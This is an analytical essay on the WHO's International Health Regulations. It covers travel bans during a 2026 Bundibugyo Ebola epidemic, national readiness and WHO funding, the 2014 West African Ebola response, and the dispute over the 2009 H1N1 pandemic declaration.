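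The orders were supposed to be provisional. The first one depended on the outcome of a "comprehensive public health risk assessment", and in August the CDC (2026) still described that assessment as ongoing. Renewing a ban every month easily meets Article 43's three-month deadline for a review. But the CDC did not make any of the three renewals depend on a completed assessment, which is the kind of review Article 43 seems to mean.

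The different treatment of citizens also drew criticism from a member of the public, who argued that the law allowed the CDC to exclude Americans too and that health should outweigh constitutional concerns. The CDC (2026) replied that the comment was outside the scope of its July order. The government still extended restrictions to citizens, using the Department of Homeland Security's power to keep people off flights. Hunnicutt (2026) reported the change on 14 July in *US to block citizens in Congo from immediate travel home, citing Ebola*. Within days, seven American aid workers who had been fighting the epidemic were in quarantine at a US facility in Kenya.

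The November rule applies to every flight to the United States and is due to last until 18 December. Airlines must refuse to board anyone who has not signed. *New Ebola travel rule kicks in for all passengers heading to US* (James, 2026) reports that a stop at a Congolese airport counts as having been in the country, even if the passenger never left the plane. Counting such stops is hard to justify for a disease that spreads through contact with body fluids.

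Other states' responses varied widely. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reports that Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry for travelers from the affected countries on 19 May. Thailand admitted travelers from the Congo and Uganda but required 21 days of quarantine. Canada at first barred residents of three countries. From 20 July it barred any foreign national who had been in the Congo in the past 21 days, while its own citizens and permanent residents could return and quarantine. The European Union's health committee decided that even entry screening was unnecessary. On 9 June, with the World Cup about to begin in North America, the US government urged European countries to impose restrictions too, but the European Commission saw no evidence that it needed more border measures.

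Some of the Congo's closest neighbors also restricted travel across their borders. Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had been in the Congo in the previous 30 days, according to Bernama's *Who Chief Urges Countries To Reconsider Ebola Travel Restrictions* (2026), although Ebola symptoms appear within 21 days of infection. In late May Uganda closed its border with the Congo for four weeks. MyJoyOnline reports that Uganda exempted Ebola teams, humanitarian work, and food and cargo transport, which met part of the WHO's objection. Uganda was itself subject to other countries' travel bans at the time.

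The bans also affected airlines from countries that had not imposed any. KLM, the Dutch airline, canceled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because other governments' rules applied to crews as well as passengers. Brussels Airlines kept flying but had to change its rosters because the United States would refuse entry to crew members who had recently been in Uganda or the Congo.

Tedros had no power to overturn these restrictions, so on 30 May, in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, he called on governments to reconsider them. On 3 June he said that blanket restrictions were disrupting supply chains, and asked the countries concerned to lift them. The United States renewed its ban less than three weeks later. The WHO also tracks travel and trade measures and sends updates to governments, according to its *Ebola outbreak in Africa*. This lets it notice a restriction that a state has failed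 to report, but it cannot reverse the restriction.

The virus eventually spread further, to Kenya and Nigeria. In early October a Kenyan who lived in the Congo fell ill there, traveled through Kampala to Nairobi and died. Tedros again advised against restrictions, according to Arslan's report for the Turkish agency Anadolu, *DSÖ'den "Ebola vakalarının görüldüğü ülkelere yönelik seyahat ve ticaret kısıtlaması getirilmemesi" çağrısı* (2026). By mid-November, both countries had gone long enough without new cases to start the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

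The WHO's advice of late November was a little closer to what cautious governments had wanted. In May the WHO had considered entry screening outside the region unnecessary. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that the WHO now recommended targeted measures to identify and assess travelers who might have been exposed. It still opposed unnecessary interference with flights.

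### Are such restrictions lawful, and do they work?

Legal scholars disagreed over whether the travel bans of 2020 were lawful. In *Do not violate the International Health Regulations during the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020), Habibi, Burci and colleagues argued that many of the restrictions on travelers from China broke Article 43, because science did not support them and less restrictive measures were available. Von Tigerstrom and Wilson replied in *COVID-19 travel restrictions and the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) that this judgment was too sweeping. Article 43 allows states to depart from the WHO's advice, and whether a measure is lawful depends on the evidence and the alternatives at the time.

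Von Tigerstrom and Wilson have the better reading. If going beyond the WHO's advice were enough to break the rules, Article 43 would have no purpose. But even on their reading, a government must give its reasons, and by the WHO's count most of the restricting states had not even reported their measures.

The evidence suggests that the effect of travel restrictions depends heavily on the disease and the timing. *Assessing the impact of travel restrictions on international spread of the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic* (Poletto et al., 2014) simulated the cuts in air traffic and found that they would delay the spread to new countries by only a few weeks. For COVID-19, *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) estimated that closing off Wuhan delayed the epidemic within mainland China by three to five days. The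 effect abroad was much larger, with nearly 80 percent fewer exported cases until mid-February. The paper also estimated that even a 90 percent cut in travel to and from China would have changed the course of the epidemic only modestly unless governments also reduced transmission within their own countries.

Both results come from models, which depend on assumptions about how people travel and how many cases go undetected. But New Zealand's experience is consistent with both results. It closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, imposed a strict lockdown, and had stopped local transmission by June. Closing the border gains a country very little if it does nothing with the extra weeks, but an island with few arrivals and a working quarantine system can gain a lot.

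The WHO went too far in May 2026 when it said that travel restrictions have no basis in science. Its best argument was that people who cannot cross a land border legally may use a forest path instead. That was a serious objection to Uganda's closure, but it didn't apply to the American and Canadian bans, because travelers from Ituri cannot reach North America by land. The stronger objection to those bans was the damage to the response. The Citizen's *US tightens travel rules for people returning from Ebola-hit regions* reports that humanitarian organizations warned the American rules could complicate the movement of health workers. Aid workers may decide not to go to Ituri if they cannot go straight home afterward.

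Article 43's requirement to use the least restrictive adequate measure is the hardest for these governments to meet. In May, the United States screened its returning citizens and monitored their health for 21 days, and Canada quarantined its own. Both governments evidently thought these measures adequate for citizens, and the virus infects people regardless of nationality. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *New Temporary Border Measures in Response to the Ebola Disease Outbreak* (2026) argues that admitting fewer foreign visitors keeps the system for handling returning residents and aid workers effective and sustainable. That is reasonable if quarantine places are scarce, but the argument would be more convincing with figures on how many travelers were arriving and how many the system could handle, which the statement does not give.

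The American do-not-board rule removed some of the unequal treatment by restricting citizens as well, but this also moved the measure further from the least restrictive option.

### The incentive to report

Travel bans also affect the next outbreak, because governments watch what happens to countries that report one. At the end of May, China Daily quoted Tedros as saying that bans and border closures "discourage transparency and trust that saves lives". A simple model shows when this is likely to be true.

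Suppose that a government has found an outbreak and must decide whether to report it. Let *H* be the value of the outside help it expects if it reports, and *L* its expected losses from other countries' restrictions. If it stays silent, there is a probability *p* that the outbreak becomes known anyway. It then suffers the same restrictions plus an extra cost *D*, because other governments no longer trust it. Reporting is worth *H − L* to the government, and silence is worth *−p(L + D)*. It does better by reporting when:

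*H + p(L + D) > L*

The left side is the expected help plus the expected cost of being found out, and the right side is the expected loss from restrictions. The table gives an example with invented numbers. Amounts are in millions of dollars, with help worth 30 and lost trust costing 20.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *H + p(L + D)* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 100 | 30 + 0.4 × 120 = 78 | Stay silent |
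| Outbreak harder to hide | 0.7 | 100 | 30 + 0.7 × 120 = 114 | Report |
| Milder restrictions | 0.4 | 60 | 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 | Report, narrowly |

Restrictions appear on both sides of the inequality because a government caught hiding an outbreak suffers them too. Rearranging gives *H + pD > (1 − p)L*, so only the part of the loss that silence might avoid deters reporting. If an outbreak is almost certain to come out, even harsh restrictions give a government little reason to hide it. The WHO's ability to learn of outbreaks from news reports and other countries therefore partly substitutes for sanctions. It does less to stop a government from admitting an outbreak and then withholding details, as China did with the genome of the COVID-19 virus.

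The model leaves out the harm an outbreak does at home while the government keeps it secret. That harm should make reporting more attractive. The model also treats the government as a single decision-maker, but a provincial official who expects to lose a job over bad news may stay silent even when the country would gain from reporting. Nor does the model apply to an outbreak that nobody has recognized, since the government cannot decide whether to report it.

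South Africa's experience in 2021 shows how large *L* can be. The country reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus to the WHO on 24 November, and within days Britain, the United States and many other countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that this amounted to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". The restrictions probably gained little time, since the variant was already spreading elsewhere.

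Uganda had a similar complaint in 2026. By 22 May it had found no further spread from its first two cases, but it still faced entry bans and lost flights. According to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026), Tedros visited Kampala in June and called the restrictions unnecessary because Uganda was reporting openly. He said they hurt its economy and did little to stop the disease.

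The United States barred travelers from South Sudan without citing a confirmed case there, so before the country had anything to report, it suffered much of the harm that reporting brings. In the model's terms, it had already lost part of *L* whatever it did. That weakens the reason to hide a first case, but governments also learn that having no confirmed cases will not protect them.

This evidence doesn't prove that restrictions cause concealment. A successfully hidden outbreak leaves no record, and the officials who said in a survey that they feared the consequences of notifying the WHO may have notified it anyway. But the mechanism is plausible enough to take seriously. The WHO has little control over *L*, because it can only ask governments to lift their bans. It can do more about *H* if it can get experts, supplies and money to a country soon after the first report.

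## Readiness, staff and money, and the Ebola epidemics of 2014 and 2026

Outside help takes days or weeks to arrive, so the first response to an outbreak depends on the laboratories, staff and plans that a country already has. The Regulations require every State Party to build a minimum set of these, called core capacities, before an emergency. The WHO is supposed to help states build them, and to send experts and supplies when a state's own capacities are not enough. In the two largest Ebola epidemics on record, in West Africa from 2014 and in the Congo in 2026, the worst-hit countries were not ready and the help fell short.

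### The duty to build core capacities

Article 5 requires states to be able to detect, assess and report outbreaks, and Article 13 requires them to be able to respond. Under Annex 1, a government needs a reporting chain from clinic to ministry, a national emergency plan, specialist staff it can send to an outbreak, and access to laboratories at home or abroad. Its response teams also need a direct line, at any hour, to officials senior enough to approve containment measures.

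The annex sets almost no quantities. For example, it requires governments to be able to test samples but does not specify how many. Bartolini (2020), in *The Failure of 'Core Capacities' Under the WHO International Health Regulations*, argues that this vagueness makes it unclear what states are expected to achieve.

States had five years from June 2007 to establish the required capacities. They could get two more years by sending the WHO a justification and a plan, and could ask the Director-General for a final two in exceptional circumstances. In 2012, 118 states requested the first extension and another 38 failed to report. In 2014, 81 requested the second and 48 sent nothing. A Review Committee that examined the second round criticized countries that were making no progress, according to Legge (2025), but it could only advise. At the end of 2015, 127 of 192 countries still fell short of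 the full requirements. After the last extensions ran out in 2016, the Director-General reported that many countries had not established the capacities, but did not name the countries.

Articles 5 and 13 set the same duties and deadlines for rich and poor countries. Under Article 44, states and the WHO should help countries that need it, but only "to the extent possible", so poor countries were bound by these duties without any guarantee of help.

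The 2024 amendments added to the capacities that states must have. According to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which marks each change to the text, states must now also be able to prevent outbreaks, give people access to health services during a response, address misinformation, and respond even in "fragile and humanitarian settings". But the deadline is still five years after the Regulations first took effect for each state. For most states that deadline passed in 2012, so on a literal reading the new duties were 13 years overdue when they took effect in 2025.

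### Scoring readiness

Governments report on their own capacities every year. The WHO's 2010 questionnaire had more than 250 yes-or-no questions, many about concrete matters such as staff training and stockpiles. In 2018 the WHO replaced it with a form on which governments rate themselves from one to five on 24 indicators. More governments replied, 189 in 2018 compared with 127 in 2016, but their answers reveal less. A state can claim the top level for emergency resources by reporting that it regularly tests and updates its "mechanisms" for mobilizing them. The WHO publishes the scores but does not visit to check them, and a state that reports late or not at all faces no consequences.

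The Joint External Evaluation, introduced in 2016, adds an outside check. The government first scores itself in 19 technical areas, and foreign experts then visit, examine documents and question officials. States can choose whether to take part. The state must approve the experts, and their report is published only if the state agrees. By Bartolini's count, experts had carried out 112 missions by 2020, and states had allowed 96 reports to be published.

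The experts' scores differed from those in the states' own annual reports by around 20 percent. Lowering every state's self-reported score would not correct for this, because some governments may exaggerate their readiness to avoid embarrassment and others may understate it to attract aid.

Even by governments' own reports, supplemented with some WHO data, about two-thirds of states were at or below level 3 of 5 in 2018.

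### Did the scores predict anything?

Haider and colleagues (2020) found that countries' Joint External Evaluation scores did not correlate with how quickly they detected COVID-19 or how many of their people died of it. They found the same for the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of readiness by private organizations. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a much larger study published in The Lancet in 2022, covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and also found no meaningful link between readiness scores and infection rates or death rates among the infected. Countries whose people trusted the government and one another had lower infection rates.

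These results make well-prepared countries look worse than they were, because countries with high scores tend to have older populations, which COVID-19 hit harder, and to count deaths more completely. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems by adjusting for age and using estimates of excess deaths. They found that countries with higher scores on the private index had done better, but they did not test the WHO's own scores.

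The most likely explanation is that the scores measure what a government has, which matters, but not whether the government will use it. A score for emergency planning, for example, doesn't measure whether a president will follow the plan. The United States ranked first in the 2019 edition of the private index and then had one of the higher death rates among rich countries.

### West Africa, 2014–2016

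The West African epidemic probably began in December 2013, when a small boy died in Meliandou, a forest village in southern Guinea. Doctors there had no experience of Ebola, whose early symptoms resemble those of malaria. The WHO received its first report on 23 March 2014, and the disease was in Liberia within days.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that was treating many of the patients, warned on 31 March that the epidemic was spreading on an unprecedented scale. A WHO spokesman replied that the cases were sporadic. In late June, MSF said the epidemic was out of control and its teams had reached their limits. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, more than four months after the first report.

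Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had too few people and laboratories to track the disease, and *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* adds that authorities played down the outbreak's scale. The foreign response was short of trained staff willing to go. *Is the global health community prepared for future pandemics?* says the WHO could not assemble 100 doctors, 100 nurses and 100 tons of equipment within two or three days and fly them to a crisis. The WHO had advisers, guidelines and country offices. MSF had treatment centers, but these soon had more patients than they could handle.

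The declaration did not create this capacity. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* reports that six weeks passed after the declaration before the United States committed $750 million and announced plans to send 3,000 military personnel. In that time, deaths more than tripled, from under 1,000 to about 3,000.

On 19 September the UN Secretary-General set up the United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, separate from the WHO, to coordinate logistics, technical help and money. It was the UN's first mission to fight a disease. The Regulations made the WHO responsible for coordinating the response, but the UN took over much of that work once the epidemic was too large for the WHO to handle. By the end of the year the US Congress had agreed on $5.4 billion in emergency funding, according to *Between Securitisation and Neglect*. Thousands of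 foreign health workers staffed new treatment units, and donors set up dozens of laboratories.

The epidemic ended in 2016 after more than 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths, nearly all of them in the three countries where it first spread.

### The Interim Assessment Panel

In January 2015, the WHO's Executive Board asked for an outside review. Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, led the six-member Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015). In its first report, that May, the panel said it was still unclear why warnings between May and July 2014 had not led to an adequate response. According to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015), the panel also found that the WHO was still unable to handle a similar crisis.

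In its final report, in July, the panel found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. It concluded that the WHO had neither the capacity nor the organizational culture to deliver a full emergency response. Less than a quarter of the WHO's budget came from members' dues, and it had no core funds for emergencies, so it had to ask for money after an epidemic had started. The panel called for changes at all three levels of the organization: headquarters, the regional offices and the country offices.

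The criticism of the delay is fair, but the six weeks after 8 August suggest that the lack of staff and money did at least as much harm. If Chan had declared the emergency in June, governments might still have taken six weeks to act, but they would have faced a much smaller epidemic. When cases double every few weeks, a late response needs many more beds, so the delay and the shortages made each other worse.

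### What the WHO built afterwards

In May 2015 the Assembly created the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, with a target of $100 million. The fund lets the WHO pay for the first weeks of a response while it appeals to donors, and the WHO can release the first money within a day. A WHO committee had proposed such a fund in 2011, and if governments had set it up then, the WHO would have had it when Guinea first reported Ebola.

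A year later the Assembly approved the Health Emergencies Programme, which put emergency staff in the WHO's Geneva, regional and country offices under a single line of command. Confusion between these offices had slowed the WHO's response to Ebola in 2014. The programme began with a budget of $494 million for 2016 and 2017, $160 million more than the WHO had planned to spend on emergencies. Through the programme, the WHO gained staff who could run an operation in the field, as they did during the Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo from 2018.

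These sums are small compared with the cost of a large epidemic. The Contingency Fund's target is less than 2 percent of what Congress approved for Ebola in 2014. The fund depends on voluntary contributions and must be replenished after each use. It can pay for the first few weeks of a WHO response, but after that the WHO has to wait for donors again.

### The WHO's finances

The WHO's two main sources of income are assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues based mainly on the size of each member's economy, and voluntary gifts from governments and foundations. Bartolini reports that voluntary gifts made up nearly 80 percent of the budget in 2020, and that donors had earmarked much of that money. Donors can fund work on a disease they care about, such as polio, but few want to pay for epidemiologists to be on standby for an unknown disease.

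In 2022 the Assembly agreed to raise dues in steps, aiming to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31. The American withdrawal disrupted this plan. The United States had been the largest contributor, owing 22 percent of all dues and giving far more in voluntary funds. In May 2025, with the withdrawal pending, the Assembly approved a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, down from the $5.3 billion the secretariat had first proposed. Members also raised their dues by 20 percent, which made the WHO's income more reliable but did not replace the funding it was losing.

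In November 2025 the WHO said it would lose nearly a quarter of its workforce, more than 2,000 posts, by mid-2026. The Bundibugyo virus began to spread in the Congo during the last months of these cuts, the largest in the WHO's history.

The amended Regulations offer little financial relief. They set up a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to analyze needs, tell states which funds exist and help them apply, but it has no capital of its own. The committee of States Parties must agree by consensus on how it will work. States must maintain or increase their own spending, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024) is more optimistic that the mechanism will make finance predictable, but notes that the WHO has limited authority to get medical products to countries that need them. The Pandemic Fund, set up in 2022, already exists to help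 countries implement the Regulations (Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* describes the American law behind it). It mainly pays for building capacities in advance, so it cannot cover most of a large emergency response.

### How the Congo missed Bundibugyo

The Congo has more experience of Ebola than any other country, and the 2026 epidemic was its 17th outbreak. But the Zaire species of the virus had caused 15 of the 16 earlier outbreaks, and the country had equipped itself for that species.

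Michigan Public's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough* (2026) reports that health officials in northeastern DRC began to worry about suspicious deaths in mid-April. They sent samples to the laboratory in Bunia, which tested the first ones on 30 April. The laboratory used GeneXpert, an automated machine that the country uses for most of its Ebola surveillance. The results were negative because the test could detect only the Zaire species.

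A negative result for a patient with the symptoms of Ebola should have led to a wider test. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, head of the national laboratory in Kinshasa, told reporters that the staff in Bunia set the samples aside (MyJoyOnline). Only laboratories in Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away, and the rebel-held city of Goma could identify other species of the virus. The national laboratory made the diagnosis on 15 May, about a month after officials first became concerned.

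The virus had been spreading for longer than that. The first known suspected patient, a nurse in Bunia, fell ill on 24 April but had probably caught it from someone else. The Red Cross thought three of its workers had been exposed in late March. According to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026), there were 246 suspected cases at the time of the announcement, five times as many as when West Africa's epidemic became public in 2014. West Africa's epidemic took about six months to reach the size the Congo's had reached by the start of June. This might mean Bundibugyo had been spreading for months too, or that it had spread faster because miners and traders move constantly through Ituri.

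The health workers in Ituri noticed unusual deaths and reported them, as Annex 1 requires of the local level. The failure came at the next step. On the WHO's self-assessment form, a state earns the top score for laboratories if it has systems to send specimens from every health facility to a reference laboratory. A state could truthfully report having such systems and still miss an outbreak if nobody thinks a negative sample is worth sending.

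The Congo lacked a suitable field test because of failures well beyond its borders. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that GeneXpert accepts only cartridges made by its manufacturer, Cepheid, which had not made one for Bundibugyo. Funding for new tests rises during an outbreak and falls afterwards, so developers often abandon tests half-finished. The WHO published specifications for better Ebola tests in 2015 but could not make a company produce them.

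### The course of the epidemic

The table gives confirmed totals for the Congo from the WHO's outbreak notices, except for the 20 June figures, which come from allAfrica's *Ebola in DR Congo* (2026). The last column gives the average daily number of new cases since the previous row.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths | New cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | 91 | – |
| 20 June | 780 | 180 | 19 |
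| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 75 |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | 80 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 62 |

By 24 November the Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths (Xinhua). The total had doubled about every 23 days in the summer, but the next doubling, from late August, took 83 days. By the start of December the epidemic had stopped accelerating, though it was still very large, with active transmission in 44 health zones.

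The response probably deserves some of the credit. In June the CDC projected that there could be 20,000 cases by August, more than three times the number confirmed by the end of August. The gap is weak evidence that the response helped, because such projections often assume that nothing changes, and confirmed counts leave out undetected cases. The growth in capacity is easier to document. By 20 June the Congo had some 400 treatment beds, and two of its laboratories could together test nearly 1,000 samples a day. Health workers were following up about 45 percent of known contacts in early June, and between 79 and 84 percent during October and November.

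These improvements came after the virus had already been spreading for a long time. In June, a WHO official rated the response "about three or four" out of ten compared with what was needed. In late August, the WHO believed it had slowed the spread but not reversed it, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Condemns 'Indifference' As Ebola Cases Mount in DR Congo* (2026).

Health workers were also still finding many patients too late. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 occurred outside treatment centers (WHO (2026)). People who die at home can infect their families and the mourners who touch their bodies. The high rate of contact follow-up covers only the contacts health workers have listed. It is less reassuring when more than 60 percent of deaths happen outside treatment centers, because many contacts are probably missing from the lists.

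### Vaccines, conflict and money

The Congo's epidemic of 2018–2020 is the best comparison for separating the causes. It struck the same two provinces as the 2026 epidemic, Ituri and North Kivu, during an armed conflict. The WHO took almost a year to declare an emergency, and the epidemic ended with about 3,500 cases and nearly 2,300 deaths. In 2026 the WHO declared an emergency within two weeks of the first alert, but the epidemic had more than three times as many cases by December.

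The most important difference was probably medical. The Zaire species caused the epidemic of 2018, and the Congo had a working field test and a highly effective vaccine for it. Health workers vaccinated more than 300,000 people, starting with patients' contacts and the contacts of those contacts. Nobody had an approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo. After 45 days there was still no approved bedside test for it, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45*. In late November the WHO's Emergency Committee was still calling for faster trials of vaccines and treatments.

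The missing vaccine is only part of the explanation, because West Africa had no approved vaccine either, and isolation, contact tracing and safe burials eventually stopped its epidemic. Those methods require health workers to reach patients and patients to trust them, and the conflict did most damage to this access and trust.

*Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an attack in early November on Cantine-Aloya, a town in North Kivu. The attackers killed 66 people, including three health workers, and burned three health facilities. Three Ebola patients and 1,000 contacts fled. Each contact who disappears may start a new chain of infection where nobody is watching. The UN's migration agency found 71 people with Ebola by screening travelers on routes that the authorities did not monitor.

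Mistrust was a problem even where there was no fighting, because a family that fears the treatment center will keep a patient at home. In August, MSF reported particularly high levels of mistrust in North Kivu, where Ebola was reaching areas with few trained staff and little experience of the disease.

Funding is the hardest cause to assess. Critics blamed the late detection on the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, and on staff cuts at the CDC. According to Think Global Health, gaps in capacity and a shortage of money for surveillance probably helped the virus spread unnoticed. That is plausible for the weeks before 30 April, when more field staff might have found the early cases. Underfunding does not explain the false negatives in Bunia, since the same machine would have given the same result in a well-funded laboratory.

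After the declaration, the WHO and Africa CDC drew up a $518 million joint plan for June to November. Africa CDC had said at the end of May that early pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million within a week. In mid-July the WHO had less than half the money it needed (CNA, *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola*, 2026). In November the migration agency was still almost $60 million short.

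MSF's president, Javid Abdelmoneim, complained instead that donors had given "vast amounts of money", yet many frontline responders had "empty hands and empty pockets". Both complaints can be true, because a plan can be underfunded as a whole while the money that does arrive stays with agencies in the capital or in cities far from the patients. More pledges would reduce the shortfall but do little to get money to frontline responders, which MSF's account suggests was a serious problem by November.

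Conflict and the lack of a vaccine seem to have mattered more than the total amount of money. But money spent years earlier could have produced a test for the Bundibugyo virus, and perhaps a vaccine, at a small fraction of the cost of the response. Scientists had identified the virus in Uganda in 2007, and it had caused an outbreak in the Congo in 2012.

### Uganda's rapid control

In Uganda the virus spread from the first two travelers to some of their contacts and to health workers. By 6 June the country had 19 confirmed cases, two of them fatal, and the case count was the same two weeks later. In August, after a month without new cases, the Emergency Committee praised the government for controlling the disease quickly.

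Uganda had several advantages. Its Virus Research Institute in Entebbe has a laboratory that specializes in viruses like Ebola, a short drive from the capital, where the first cases appeared. The country had dealt with several species of Ebola before, including Bundibugyo, so its doctors had less reason to think only of the Zaire species. No armed group was attacking its treatment centers.

Uganda also faced a much easier task. It identified its first patients at almost the same time as the Congo identified its outbreak, and most of its chains of infection led back to a few known travelers. The Congo already had hundreds of suspected cases. Uganda's success is good evidence that a prepared country can stop Bundibugyo without a vaccine if it catches the virus early, but much weaker evidence that the same measures would have worked in Ituri in mid-May.

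### What the early declaration achieved

The declaration quickly drew attention, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Gates Foundation promised help soon afterwards. Some of them would probably have done so anyway, because the Congo had already announced the outbreak on 15 May.

The effect on testing is easier to trace. On 26 May the WHO invited manufacturers to submit Bundibugyo tests for emergency listing, a fast review intended mainly for declared emergencies. By 8 June, more than 90 manufacturers had told FIND, a diagnostics non-profit, that they had a test or were developing one, though most were at an early stage. The South Korean RadiOne, the machine that did most to speed up testing, was already in the Congo because health officials had evaluated it for mpox. WHO's *Decentralized testing speeds up Ebola response* (2026) describes how the hospital in Mongbwalu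 received such tabletop machines soon after the outbreak became official and no longer had to send every sample to Kinshasa. By June, according to a technician in the region, results took one to twelve hours.

These machines helped, but KH Medical, the small company that makes them, had few to spare. A month into the response, MSF found that North Kivu had only one laboratory able to test blood samples (Arab News' *MSF warns of 'dangerous gaps' in Ebola response in DR Congo*).

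The declaration could not make up for the month lost before the diagnosis, gave the WHO no power over the armed groups, and did not oblige any government to pay. Declaring an emergency requires little of the Director-General, which is partly why Tedros could do it so fast in 2026. Treatment centers, trained staff and tests take months to put in place, even when money is available.

When less help arrives than was promised, the next government also has less reason to report an outbreak. The entry bans began within two days of the declaration, but two months later the WHO still lacked more than half the money for the response.

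## Who checks the WHO, and the dispute over H1N1 influenza

In April 2009 Margaret Chan became the first Director-General to declare an international emergency under the new Regulations, in response to a new strain of influenza that turned out to be mild for most people. Within a year, critics claimed that she had declared a false pandemic to the benefit of drug companies. The dispute tested whether the WHO could answer for how it had used its authority.

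### From La Gloria to phase 6

Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the Review Committee that examined the pandemic. Its report, the WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), describes the events in detail.

By 6 April 2009, Mexican health workers had counted 444 cases of respiratory illness in La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people. The WHO's regional office for the Americas noticed local news reports and asked Mexico about them on 12 April. Mexico confirmed the outbreak and said it might be an international emergency. Meanwhile, two children in southern California had caught an unfamiliar influenza virus. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the Mexican and Californian viruses were genetically identical.

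Chan declared the emergency two days later, on the advice of an Emergency Committee that met by teleconference. By then Mexico had reported nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths.

The committee also advised Chan on a second alarm, a six-phase scale in the WHO's influenza guidance. The scale was meant to help governments time their preparations, but it was not part of the Regulations and had no legal force. The WHO published the latest version on 25 April, the day of the declaration.

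| Phase | Test in the 2009 guidance | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters in people | In force on 25 April |
| 4 | Spread between people that can sustain outbreaks in communities | From 27 April |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region | From 29 April |
| 6 (pandemic) | The same, plus a country in another WHO region | From 11 June |

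These tests measure how far a virus has spread, not how ill it makes people, so an outbreak of a mild virus could count as a pandemic under the guidance.

The last step, to phase 6, took six weeks, partly because governments resisted it. At the World Health Assembly in May, several countries made what John Mackenzie, the chair of the Emergency Committee, called "quite an impassioned plea" against the move without good evidence of sustained spread elsewhere. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Two days later the committee unanimously advised moving to phase 6, and Chan announced that a pandemic had begun. She expected it to be of moderate severity, at least at first, and said that most patients recovered quickly, often without treatment.

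### How many people died

Chan ended the emergency on 10 August 2010. By then, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths. In 2012, Fatimah Dawood and colleagues published a modeled estimate of about 284,000 deaths in the first year, with a range from 151,700 to 575,400.

The confirmed figure includes only patients who were tested, and many people died without a test. Dawood's team instead estimated how many people fell ill and what share of them died. They used data from a few countries and adjusted for higher death rates from respiratory disease in poorer regions. They also counted deaths from heart disease that influenza had probably brought on, which doctors may never link to the virus. About half of the estimated deaths were in Africa and Southeast Asia, where laboratories were scarce. The range is wide because data from those regions were sparse.

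The modeled death toll of the H1N1 pandemic is similar to that of an ordinary influenza season. The WHO estimated at the time that seasonal influenza killed 250,000 to 500,000 people a year. Comparing the pandemic's 18,500 confirmed deaths with that estimate misleadingly makes the pandemic look trivial, because the first figure is a count and the second comes from a model.

The victims were much younger, however. In the United States, 87 percent of those who died were under 65. Compared with a typical season, the risk of death was seven times higher for children and 12 times higher for working-age adults. Earlier exposure to related viruses may have given older people some protection. The disease was mild for most people in most countries, but each death meant more years of life lost than a typical influenza death.

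### Contracts, a web page and a secret committee

Before 2009, some governments had signed contracts with vaccine manufacturers that would take effect only when the WHO declared a pandemic. The move to phase 6 triggered these contracts and committed the governments to large purchases, although the WHO had designed the phase label for planning. Its legal declaration in April had not triggered them.

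Many of these purchases went to waste. Governments had expected each person to need two doses, but one was usually enough, and public concern had faded in some countries by the time supplies were plentiful. France had ordered 94 million doses and canceled 50 million of them in January 2010. Poorer countries, by contrast, were short of vaccine. The donated doses that the WHO distributed to them became available only in late February 2010, and 78 million eventually reached 77 countries.

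The WHO had also changed how it described a pandemic. Until 4 May 2009, a page on its website said that pandemics caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". That day WHO staff removed the phrase without notice. Critics concluded that the WHO had rewritten its definition to fit a mild virus.

Fineberg's committee compared the guidelines of 1999, 2005 and 2009. The 1999 version linked a pandemic to serious illness and death in at least one segment of the population. The 2005 version listed severity among the factors that might affect a change of phase, and the 2009 version separated severity from the phases. The WHO had begun the 2009 revision in November 2007 and invited public comments on a draft in the autumn of 2008, months before anyone knew of the new virus, so it had not rewritten its guidance for H1N1. The virus might well have met the 1999 wording anyway, because it badly affected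 some pregnant women and young adults. But few people read the guidelines, and the WHO's website had given the public good reason to expect something far worse.

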